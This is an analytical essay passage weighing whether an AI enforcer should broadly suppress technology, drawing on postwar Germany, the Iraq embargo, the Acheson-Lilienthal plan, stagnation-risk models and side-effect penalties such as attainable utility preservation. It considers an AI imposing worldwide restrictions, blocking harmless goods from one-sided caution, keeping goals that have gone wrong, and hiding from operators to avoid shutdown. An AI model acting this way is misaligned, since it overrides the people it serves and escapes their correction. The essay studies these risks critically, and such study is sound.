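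The Allies soon chose a narrower policy for science. The Allied Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) banned applied research on military subjects and on a list of other topics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (1946) reported that the list included applied nuclear physics, rocket propulsion, gas turbines and the remote control of aircraft. The Council allowed the death penalty for the most serious violations.

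Within a year of the order to close nearly every German laboratory, the Allies had begun to intervene later, between the laboratory and the factory. Fundamental research could continue unless it was directly military or needed large installations that would also suit military work. The US military government (OMGUS) explained that laboratory research was not menacing in itself, so the Allies concentrated on stopping military discoveries from reaching the testing stage. Applied work with both civilian and possible military uses needed a licence, regular reports and inspections. German engineers still lost useful civilian work, such as research on gas turbines, which airliners use as well as fighters.

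### The cost to the occupiers and the reversal of 1947

In early 1947, President Truman sent Herbert Hoover, a former president who had organised food relief after the First World War, to report on Germany. Hoover's reports, held by the Hoover Presidential Library, describe severe hunger in the American and British zones. An ordinary adult's ration was 1,550 calories a day, while nutritionists recommended a temporary minimum of 2,000. Hamburg had a reported 10,000 cases of famine oedema, a swelling caused by starvation. American and British taxpayers were spending nearly $600 million a year to prevent mass starvation.

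Hoover argued that the industrial limits would make this bill permanent. The most restricted industries had supplied 60 to 70 per cent of Germany's peacetime exports, which had paid for imported food. The limits would also reduce food production, because farms needed at least 500,000 tons of nitrogen a year for fertiliser and German factories would eventually make fewer than 200,000. Some of that nitrogen and much of the phosphate were by-products of steelmaking, so the Allies' limit on steel, meant to stop Germany from building tanks, would also leave farmers short of fertiliser.

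Restricting German industry would hurt other countries too. Europe's factories ran partly on German machinery and could not get spare parts. Germany had bought over half of Turkey's exports and more than a third of Greece's. French and Swedish iron mines would stand idle until somebody else built steelworks. Hoover warned that the restrictions would "keep Europe in rags".

Hoover also thought Germany could not become a farming state unless the Allies exterminated or moved 25 million people. He argued that almost every industry had some war potential. He proposed to keep Germany without an army, navy or air force, free its industry, and send inspectors to check that no factory made arms. He wrote that "two score of intelligent men" could do the checking. It is hard to believe that 40 people could inspect a country of about 70 million, and Hoover gave no calculation for the number.

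Hoover made a stronger case about administrative costs in a letter on Japan, where the United States had imposed similar limits. He thought that enforcing ceilings on so many industries would require running a planned economy from abroad, and that the United States could not find enough competent people to do that for years, though it could find a small inspection staff. If he was right, broad suppression cost more to administer than inspection, even before counting the lost production.

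Hoover wanted to cut spending, and the limits were only one reason for the hunger he described. Bombing and fighting had destroyed about a quarter of the urban housing in the two western zones. Germany had lost the land that grew a quarter of its food, and millions of expelled Germans had arrived from the east. The limits were targets for 1949, so they could hardly have caused the shortages of 1947. Uncertainty did more immediate harm, because owners who did not know which factories the Allies would remove or destroy could not tell where to start work.

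In August 1947 the Americans and British raised most of the ceilings on industry in their two zones. The *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (German History in Documents and Images, 1947) gives two reasons. The 1946 plan had assumed that the occupiers would treat Germany as one economy, but they had not, and its steel limit was too low to support even the reduced industry it allowed. The new steel limit was 10.7 million tons for the two zones alone, and total industrial capacity would be roughly what it had been in 1936. The Allies would still remove or destroy between 40 and 50 per cent of chemical capacity, but over three quarters of this was wartime explosives plants. Aluminium and magnesium production stayed banned, but the new plan came much closer than the 1946 plan to removing only the arms industry.

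The Allies lifted their restrictions on West Germany gradually. When they handed most government back to West Germans, they kept their powers over disarmament, related research and restricted industries (Federal Register, 1949). Military Wiki's *Morgenthau Plan*, a user-written history, says that the Allies had removed equipment from 706 plants in western Germany by 1950 and that the last restrictions ended in May 1955. It also cites the historian Vladimir Petrov, who concluded that Allied policy delayed Europe's reconstruction by several years and cost the United States billions of dollars.

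West Germany has not started a war since, but the ceilings explain little of this, because the strictest ones lasted only 17 months, when Germany had no army and foreign troops occupied the whole country. Peace also held after the ceilings rose, as Hoover predicted, but this doesn't prove that his inspectors would have been enough, since Allied troops stayed in West Germany for decades.

### Iraq's imports

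The United Nations Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the Gulf War drove the Iraqi army out, the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq depended on oil exports to pay for food, medicine and machinery, so the embargo affected nearly everyone in the country.

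The Council later created the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell some oil and spend part of the proceeds on approved civilian goods. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, Iraq first exported oil under the programme in December 1996, more than six years after the embargo began. A year later the UN Secretary-General found that the programme was not meeting Iraqis' needs for food and medicine. In February 1998 the Council raised the limit on oil sales to about $5.3 billion every six months.

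Permission was then a bigger obstacle than money. A sanctions committee of the Council's members reviewed import contracts, and MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002) reports that any one member could delay a contract indefinitely. Members often objected that goods might also have a military use, or that the supplier had not given enough technical detail. In one week in May, before the system changed, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24 worth $238 million on hold, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The new holds included a $147 million contract for electrical equipment and others for diesel locomotives. The total value on hold reached some $3.7 billion, or about 70 per cent of what Iraq could earn in six months under the 1998 limit.

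The governments on the committee had little reason to approve shipments quickly. If one of them released the wrong shipment, it might help Iraq build a weapon and would be blamed for it. It lost almost nothing by holding up a harmless generator, while Iraqis went without electricity for their homes, hospitals and water pumps. An AI that considered only the risk of missing a weapon, and not the harm caused by delays, would also hold up harmless goods.

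Nobody can say exactly how much suffering the holds caused, because wartime bombing had wrecked power stations and water plants before the oil-for-food programme began, and the Iraqi government decided how to spend much of the money it had. The best-known estimate of the embargo's death toll, half a million additional deaths of young children, relied on a 1999 survey that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran with the Iraqi government in most of the country. Later surveys did not find the large rise in child mortality that the 1999 survey reported. This casts serious doubt on the estimate, but it does not mean that the embargo was harmless. The Secretary-General's finding about food and medicine does not depend on the disputed survey.

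GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2002 that the Iraqi government was using illegal revenue to buy prohibited items and bring them in through numerous crossing points. Anyone buying parts for a secret programme had good reason to avoid official channels, so the committee's checks fell most heavily on the buyers who used them, such as the power and railway authorities.

Closing Iraq's illegal trade routes required help from neighbours who profited from them. According to a campaign newsletter on the University of Cambridge website, Turkey got anti-smuggling clauses removed from a draft resolution in 1999. In 2001, the plan was to pay neighbouring countries for their lost trade, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that they still refused any limits on trade with Iraq, legal or illegal. France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions much further than the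 United States did.

Until May 2002, a Security Council member could stop a civilian contract with Iraq by raising a doubt. That month the Council agreed on a narrower system. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) records a unanimous vote for a Goods Review List, which named the items that might have military uses. UN staff would check each contract's technical details within ten days, and weapons experts would then compare it with the list. Contracts that contained no listed items would go ahead.

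The sanctions committee told the UN Security Council (2003) that the change had eased civilian supplies while strengthening control of goods with both civilian and military uses. This is plausible, because experts with fewer contracts to review can examine each one more carefully. But the committee was judging its own work, and the start was slow. UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002) reports that the first batch of old contracts to clear the new system was 14 contracts worth $7.6 million. The American-led invasion of March 2003 came less than a year after the vote, so the new system never had a proper test.

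### What the weapons inspectors achieved

The Council also sent weapons inspectors, who worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 they had the Al Hakam factory demolished. Iraq had said it made animal feed, but had used it to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. One clue to the biological programme was that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. The inspectors needed records of those imports and people who could interpret them, but did not need to stop hospitals from buying growth medium.

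After the inspectors left in 1998, outsiders could no longer tell what Iraq was doing. In 2002 GAO reported indications that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction, a common belief at the time. After the invasion, American-led investigators found only remnants of old chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The embargo had stayed in place for years after most of its purpose had been achieved, partly because import controls reveal so little about whether a weapons programme still exists. An AI that relied on broad suppression would have the same difficulty telling when it could stop.

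The embargo probably contributed to disarmament. It kept money and parts from the Iraqi government, and the hope of ending it gave Saddam Hussein a reason to admit inspectors and get rid of weapons. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the inspectors. But an embargo works as a bargaining tool only if the target believes compliance will end it. An enforcer that plans to keep people technologically weak permanently cannot offer them an end to the restrictions in return for cooperation.

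### A short list of dangerous steps

In March 1946, the same month the Allies agreed on their German ceilings, the State Department published a different approach in its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). A committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal wrote the report. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, their task was to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy while promoting its use for the benefit of society, so suppressing nuclear science would have met only half of that aim.

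The committee divided nuclear work into safe activities and dangerous ones, which were mining uranium and thorium, producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making weapons. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or run all the mining and production, and weapons work would be limited to the authority's own research. Countries and companies could continue safe activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine and operating small research reactors, under fairly light supervision. The committee considered giving the authority a monopoly on everything nuclear, but according to Atomic Archive's chapter on the division, that would have disrupted so many industrial and economic practices that it might have made international control unachievable.

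The advisers did not believe that inspection alone could replace ownership. If every country could enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to work out whether a legal plant was secretly serving a bomb programme. They would need to know as much as the plant's own engineers, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Rival governments would also suspect one another even if nobody cheated. Under the proposal, any enrichment plant the authority did not own would be illegal, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff stayed ahead of potential cheats.

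Bill Joy's rule about verification seemed to favour banning whole fields, because broad bans are easier to check. Acheson and Lilienthal proposed banning private and national control of only a few steps, for every purpose including good ones, and leaving the rest of the field open. This suits uranium, but the same rule for DNA synthesis or computer chips would put an enforcer in charge of something that thousands of laboratories or millions of people use.

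The line between safe and dangerous was also less reliable than the advisers hoped. They expected to make nuclear fuel safer by "denaturing" it, which means mixing in other isotopes to make it hard to use in a bomb. This works reasonably well for uranium but much less so for plutonium. An enforcer with a short list of dangerous steps would therefore have to revise that list as people learned more.

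The scheme failed for political reasons before anyone could test it. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946, under which no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Americans insisted on working controls before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. The Soviets also distrusted an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. The advisers had admitted that the United States would lose its lead under the plan. Atomic Archive's section on the transition says that the plan would only speed up a loss that was coming anyway, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949. The plan's failure is good evidence that such an authority is hard to create, but very little evidence of how well one would work.

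### Which lessons apply to an AI

The 1946 ceilings on German industry lasted 17 months in the American and British zones, while the embargo on Iraq lasted almost 13 years. Part of the reason for the difference is that the ceilings also hurt the countries imposing them. Britain and the United States had to feed the Germans they had impoverished, needed German goods to rebuild Europe, and wanted western Germany on their side against the Soviet Union. The embargo mainly hurt Iraqis and did little harm to the governments that delayed Iraqi contracts. An AI enforcer with its own factories and power stations could be harmed even less by its restrictions than those governments were. It would have no taxpayers to complain about the cost of relief, no allies to lose, and no reason to care about public opinion unless its goals gave it one.

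A single AI enforcing bans worldwide would avoid several of the problems that made broad suppression ineffective. Four occupying powers had to agree on Germany's steel, and Iraq's neighbours let goods across the border. The AI would not have to bargain with other enforcers, and people would have no neighbouring country to smuggle from. Past failures therefore do not reliably show that broad suppression by an AI would fail. The damage would also be harder to repair, because Germany could recover with machines and money from the United States, but if an AI held back every country at once, none would have the missing technology to share.

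A capable AI could easily supply the planners whom Hoover thought the United States could never find, which would make production ceilings much cheaper to enforce. It could also supply any number of expert inspectors. The inspectors would probably make the larger difference, which favours inspection over ceilings. The Allies already knew how to count tons of steel, but in all three cases few people could tell what a laboratory was doing.

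Restricting an economy to prevent weapons seems likely to cause unintended damage again, because industries depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. When the Allied Control Council limited German steel production to prevent tanks from being built, it also reduced the supply of fertiliser, and it set the limit too low for the civilian industry it meant to allow. An AI could trace far more of these links than the Council could, but the world economy has many more of them, and the AI would look for them only if it had some reason to care about harm such as the loss of fertiliser.

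Finally, the Allies and the Security Council were trying to disarm governments. A government that wants tanks, missiles or enriched uranium needs large factories, so limits on steel or imports can slow it down. A few people making a pathogen need a small laboratory and some training, and Germany under the 1946 ceilings would have had plenty of both. An enforcer using broad suppression to stop them would have to go much further than the Allies did and restrict basic laboratory equipment and the teaching of biology.

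## What stagnation would cost and whether it would bring safety

An enforcer that restricted laboratory equipment and the teaching of biology would slow progress in medicine as well as in weapons. This loss is easy to underestimate because nobody could identify the patients whom the missing treatments would have saved. People would also stay poorer and less able to protect themselves from natural threats, and if progress never resumed, humanity would lose most of its potential. Their safety would depend on how dangerous the world already was when progress stopped and on how reliably the enforcer worked.

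### Medicine, wealth and protection from nature

Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks what people now alive would lose if nobody ever built superintelligence. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once. The launch still raises life expectancy if

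*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption about ageing. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The calculation is also complicated by the possibility that the enforcer might itself be a superintelligence and could supply the medicine, as Goertzel's Nanny is meant to. People would then lose their role in biological research but still gain most of the extra years. They would lose both if the enforcer closed the laboratories and offered nothing in return.

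The wealth lost to stagnation can be calculated, but its value depends on how rich people already are. The American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year per person for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes. Another century of that growth would make people about seven times as rich as they would be if growth stopped. But extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. In one version of the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption and the American average is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 to an average American, and infinite wealth would raise this only to 7. It is worth 3 to somebody who consumes a quarter as much, and catching up with the average American would double that.

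By this formula, a halt would do far more harm in poor countries than in rich ones, unless the enforcer let poor countries keep adopting existing technology. However, the formula fails for the very poor, because it implies that life at a seventh of American consumption has no value.

Natural disasters are a smaller worry, at least for the next few thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that humanity's chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. That is at most about 0.1 per cent over 1,000 years, but it could reach 68 per cent over a million. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reports that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and thinks that with enough warning people could probably divert one with a nuclear bomb on a rocket. An enforcer that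 got rid of every nuclear weapon would need another way to divert asteroids.

Natural pandemics are more pressing, because a disease can kill many millions of people without threatening the species. Bostrom points out that travel, the food trade and city life make global outbreaks more likely. Broad suppression of technology could easily leave all three in place while cutting off the supply of new vaccines.

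### Stagnation as an existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His categories include the "bang", which is sudden extinction, and the "crunch", in which human life goes on but people can never develop into something far more capable. One possible cause of a crunch is a world government that stops technological progress, perhaps under a religious or ecological movement, and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt.

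Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised people not to let it dominate their thinking unless progress slowed substantially. But he was estimating how likely the world was to drift into a crunch, so his estimate is a poor guide to a world where somebody has built an AI with worldwide surveillance and told it to prevent inventions.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists "permanent stagnation" as one of four classes of existential risk, alongside human extinction and two kinds of future that go wrong after great technological success. Humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. It might collapse and not recover, collapse repeatedly, or plateau. In Bostrom's example of a plateau, a stable global regime blocks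 further technological change.

An AI enforcer fits this definition awkwardly, because Bostrom's "humanity" includes any intelligent life that originates on Earth. If an enforcer kept improving itself while it held people back, the enforcer itself would be a technologically mature civilisation. Bostrom would presumably call this a "flawed realisation", meaning technological maturity in a dismal form that nobody can correct, but the different label would not make people any better off.

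Bostrom considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, but how close the two are depends on where future people could live. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. Extinction would prevent all of them, while stagnation would make them worse than they could have been. If people could settle other star systems, he puts the potential at 10^34 years of human life or more. A civilisation stuck with present technology could reach almost none of that, so stagnation would lose nearly as much as extinction. Both figures matter this much only to someone who agrees that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it.

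### Halts that end

Bostrom does not count a worldwide dark age as an existential disaster if people eventually come out of it. If the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, a halt of 200 years, the term of Goertzel's Nanny, loses 0.00002 per cent of it. A 1 per cent chance of a permanent halt loses 50,000 times as much in expectation. Anyone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore worry much more about whether people can end a halt than about how long it lasts.

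People alive now have more reason to worry about delay. Nearly all of them would be dead after 80 years, and Bostrom observes that a delay that long would be a disaster if the aim is for existing people to enjoy a much better world. He leaves open whether that should be the aim, and the answer determines whether a 200-year halt is close to harmless or close to a total loss.

A halt can also outlast its original purpose. Bostrom warns that survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, although good records would help. An enforcer that let industry decay could leave people with the same problem. Freezing technology at its present level would be safer in this respect than pushing it back.

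### How standing still can add to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work with the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe caused by people. Their formula for the chance S of surviving to a given year is

*S = e^(−sum of the yearly risks up to that year)*

In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays constant, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and S falls towards zero. Returning to an earlier, safer level would not solve the problem if people then began advancing again. They argue that a world reset to 1924 would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and that after enough repeats one of those standoffs would end badly.

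Their simulation gives a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, which, if it stayed constant, would mean about a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. The table compares this with two other futures, whose numbers are invented. Under "progress", the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent for a dangerous century and 0.001 per cent afterwards. Under "halt with enforcer", an AI stops progress and holds the yearly risk at 0.001 per cent.

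| Years from now | Halt at 0.1% a year | Progress | Halt with enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 39% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 42% | 5% |

Without an enforcer, the halt is safer than progress for about 500 years and more dangerous after that. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* described this kind of case, writing that stagnation might be better if the risk is low today and the coming peak is very high.

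If the halt is temporary, people still have to go through the dangerous century afterwards. Waiting 200 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds as much risk as raising the yearly risk during that century by 0.2 percentage points. The wait is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to cut the century's yearly risk from 0.5 per cent to below about 0.3 per cent.

Nothing so far explains why technology should ever become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that rich people will pay more for safety. In their fuller model,

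*yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β*

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. Better technology raises the risk, but β is larger than α, so people can lower the risk by holding their consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.

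A planner chooses x to best balance consumption and survival. At first the planner gives up no consumption, and the risk rises. Later, an extra meal or car adds little to anyone's life and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The risk falls fast enough for a chance of lasting survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Most of the estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on put γ above 1.

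With γ at 1.5, the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and by similar arithmetic a ten-year halt would lower it by slightly less. A 200-year halt at the present risk would lower it to about 53 per cent. So the model is a strong argument against long halts but a weak one against short ones.

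These results assume that governments respond sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve independently of how fast technology advances, and faster technology then reduces a decent chance of survival to none. Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model on different grounds. According to a *Summary* of his argument, that model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same family of models but concludes, more cautiously, that safety deserves more attention than faster growth, other things being equal.

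Inventing new technology may also be dangerous in itself, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and call the risk of living with existing technology state risk. If all risk is transition risk, a complete halt is safest, because people never make the later, riskier discoveries. In the abstract of the latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate is positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

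That last claim is true partly because the model has an infinite time horizon. Even a permanent risk of one in ten million a year makes catastrophe certain eventually, but over 1,000 years it amounts to only 0.01 per cent, which few people would give up much to avoid.

### How much danger progress is worth

Jones looks at the problem from the other side and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

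*v = g / δ*

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000. Jones sets g at 10 per cent, a deliberately generous estimate of what AI might achieve, and δ at 1 per cent, a figure he describes as made up, so society stops when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, v rises very slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it will be 57 per cent richer and will have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent, society should never start the AI, whether γ is 1 or 2.

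Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, all the risk comes when people first adopt the AI. With γ at 2, Jones finds that a risk of up to 4.9 per cent is acceptable for 10 per cent growth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Giving more weight to the future lowers the limit towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but in one of Jones's cases raises it above 90 per cent if AI also prolongs life.

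Jones assumes that the economy would go on growing at 2 per cent without advanced AI, so his argument for stopping supports banning that one technology, not a general halt. Applied to a general halt, with γ at 2 and his other values, his formula implies that ending ordinary growth for good would be as bad as about an 8 per cent chance of immediate extinction, or about 32 per cent if further progress would also have halved the death rate. An enforcer would have to remove at least that much risk before broad suppression was worthwhile for people with American incomes, even if they cared little about the far future.

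### When the enforcer works and when it fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case against stagnation depends on the risk that remains after progress stops, and the enforcer's job is to remove that risk. In their formula, people can make existing technology safer only by consuming less. With β set to 2, as in their simulation, cutting the risk a hundredfold would mean giving up nine tenths of all consumption. A capable enforcer might achieve the same reduction for much less, perhaps about US$140 per person, the cost of Bostrom's surveillance scheme. The table's last column would then be realistic, and stagnation could be far safer than unpoliced progress.

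But an enforcer that can do this by watching for dangerous projects would also make progress safer. Stagnation should therefore be compared with progress under the same enforcer, and it adds safety only against dangers that the enforcer cannot catch in any other way. These might include inventions that nobody recognises as dangerous until it is too late.

Stagnation also affects how well people cope if the enforcer breaks down. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, and people repair or replace it if they survive. If half of all failures end in catastrophe because people are too weak to cope, the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 40 per cent. If a more capable society gets through nine failures in ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, makes the general point that rich and technologically advanced countries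 can deal with problems they did not foresee if they are decently governed.

A weak society would also be bad at making weapons, so if the enforcer shut down cleanly, nobody would immediately be able to make a plague. For that reason, one half may be too high. This is less reassuring if old stockpiles survive or if people depend on the enforcer's machines for food and power, and it doesn't help if the enforcer keeps running with goals that have gone wrong. The enforcer could also do damage without breaking down, for instance if it misjudged a new natural disease and nobody else knew enough virology to notice.

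The rest of the world would keep changing even if technology were frozen. Governments could still fall and diseases could evolve while the enforcer's rules stayed fixed. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society stays the same when its technology does, but accepts that stasis is sometimes the smaller risk.

### The case for accepting broad restraint

A person can accept all these losses and still want a halt. The case for a halt is strongest if the present risk is low, the next few inventions are extremely dangerous, nobody can separate them from useful ones, and people can end the halt later. Waiting then takes almost nothing away from the far future. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites his earlier result that even very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

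Concern for people alive today can also justify large sacrifices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considers, this would justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. If the danger falls within the next two decades, 5 per cent could be reasonable, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. But a general halt is an expensive way to get the same safety. If an economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, a halt costs more than 5 per cent of GDP after three years, and the loss keeps growing.

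Bostrom's calculations for people alive today mostly favour short delays. If the risk from superintelligence falls as researchers learn more, the best wait is usually less than ten years, because people go on dying in the meantime. The best wait is longer if people care less about distant years of life, and in the extreme case where the risk is very high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. Under many sets of assumptions, he recommends developing superintelligence quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully. The old, the sick and the poor have reason to want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

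The mathematician Olle Häggström reads this paper as an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the result in support of acceleration, although it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he examined one part of a larger moral view and would not endorse that part on its own. Even if we accept his extreme case, it supports a lasting ban on superintelligence and gives no reason to hold back vaccines or machine tools.

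Some people who fear dangerous inventions also want to avoid a general halt. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) has come to doubt that scientists should explore basic science openly and aggressively forever, but he wants any replacement for that approach to keep most of the benefits of science. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would support measures against existential risk today only if they are "sufficiently targeted" and do little harm to progress in general.

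During a temporary halt, someone also has to develop vaccines, detectors and safer designs. Unless the enforcer does all of that itself, the work needs the same laboratories and trained biologists that broad suppression would remove.

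## Penalising the enforcer for side effects

In the earlier cost example, the enforcer's choice depended on w, the weight it gave to other people's losses. Such a weight is hard to put into practice, because nobody can list in advance everything that closing a field of science would spoil. AI researchers have met the same difficulty with much humbler machines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, imagine an agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible and will walk straight through a vase unless its designers thought of vases. Their remedy is a side-effect penalty, a term in the agent's objective that makes changes outside its task costly:

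*total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline*

The baseline is the course of events the agent compares its effects with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But it walks round the vase, because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the second or two saved.

An enforcer with a penalty like this would only need a measure on which closing the biology departments counts as a much bigger change than stopping one lethal project, rather than a list of sciences to leave alone.

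### Measuring change by lost options

A crude measure of side effects depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act then gets the maximum penalty, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. An enforcer that had permanently closed one laboratory would get no further penalty for closing all the others.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which counts how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already in it and shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to get there. At 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The deviation is

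*d = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)*

The formula sets any gain to zero, so only losses add to the penalty. If an agent pushes a box into a corner where nobody can get it out, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. It therefore gets a larger penalty than an agent that pushes the box along an open floor. The exact measure compares every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

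Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve towards that goal if it took action a in situation s and then devoted itself to the goal, with later results counting for less than earlier ones. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing:

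*penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|*

*total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale*

The scale is usually the sum of the values under inaction, so the choice of units doesn't affect the result. λ is the penalty weight.

The agent uses the auxiliary goals only to measure its side effects and never pursues them. The goals don't have to include anything people care about, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that very different goals depend on the same things. A broken machine in a factory hampers every goal that needs the machine, including the ones the designers forgot. By the same argument, an enforcer that closed down chemistry would make it harder to grow food, treat infections or build batteries, and almost any set of auxiliary goals would reflect that.

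Unlike relative reachability, AUP counts gains as well as losses, so it penalises an agent even for becoming better at useful things. It counts gains because an agent that is about to be switched off could do more for nearly every goal by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### One project or a whole field

Suppose an enforcer has four auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, so the scale is their total, 40. It can stop one dangerous project, which lowers the value of one goal to 9, or close the whole field, which lowers each of the four to 6. Closing the field earns a slightly higher task reward because it leaves fewer projects that the enforcer could miss.

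| Action | Goals afterwards | Scaled penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop one project | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 0.025 | 1.0 − 0.025λ |
| Close the field | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4λ |

Without a penalty, the enforcer shuts down the whole field. Once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 0.53, it prefers to stop only the single project, and it gives up enforcement only when λ passes 40. The designers would therefore have a wide range of weights to choose from, without having to specify anything about science.

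The result is more worrying if the enforcer has many projects to stop. Each intervention is penalised separately, so the total for 20 of them would be 0.5 (assuming that the goals recover in between), compared with 0.4 for one closure that made all 20 unnecessary. If both methods worked equally well, the penalty would favour the closure at any weight. A long list of bans already made broad suppression easier to enforce. Here it also makes broad suppression the lower-impact option, unless keeping the field closed takes further action that is penalised too.

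### Whose abilities the penalty protects

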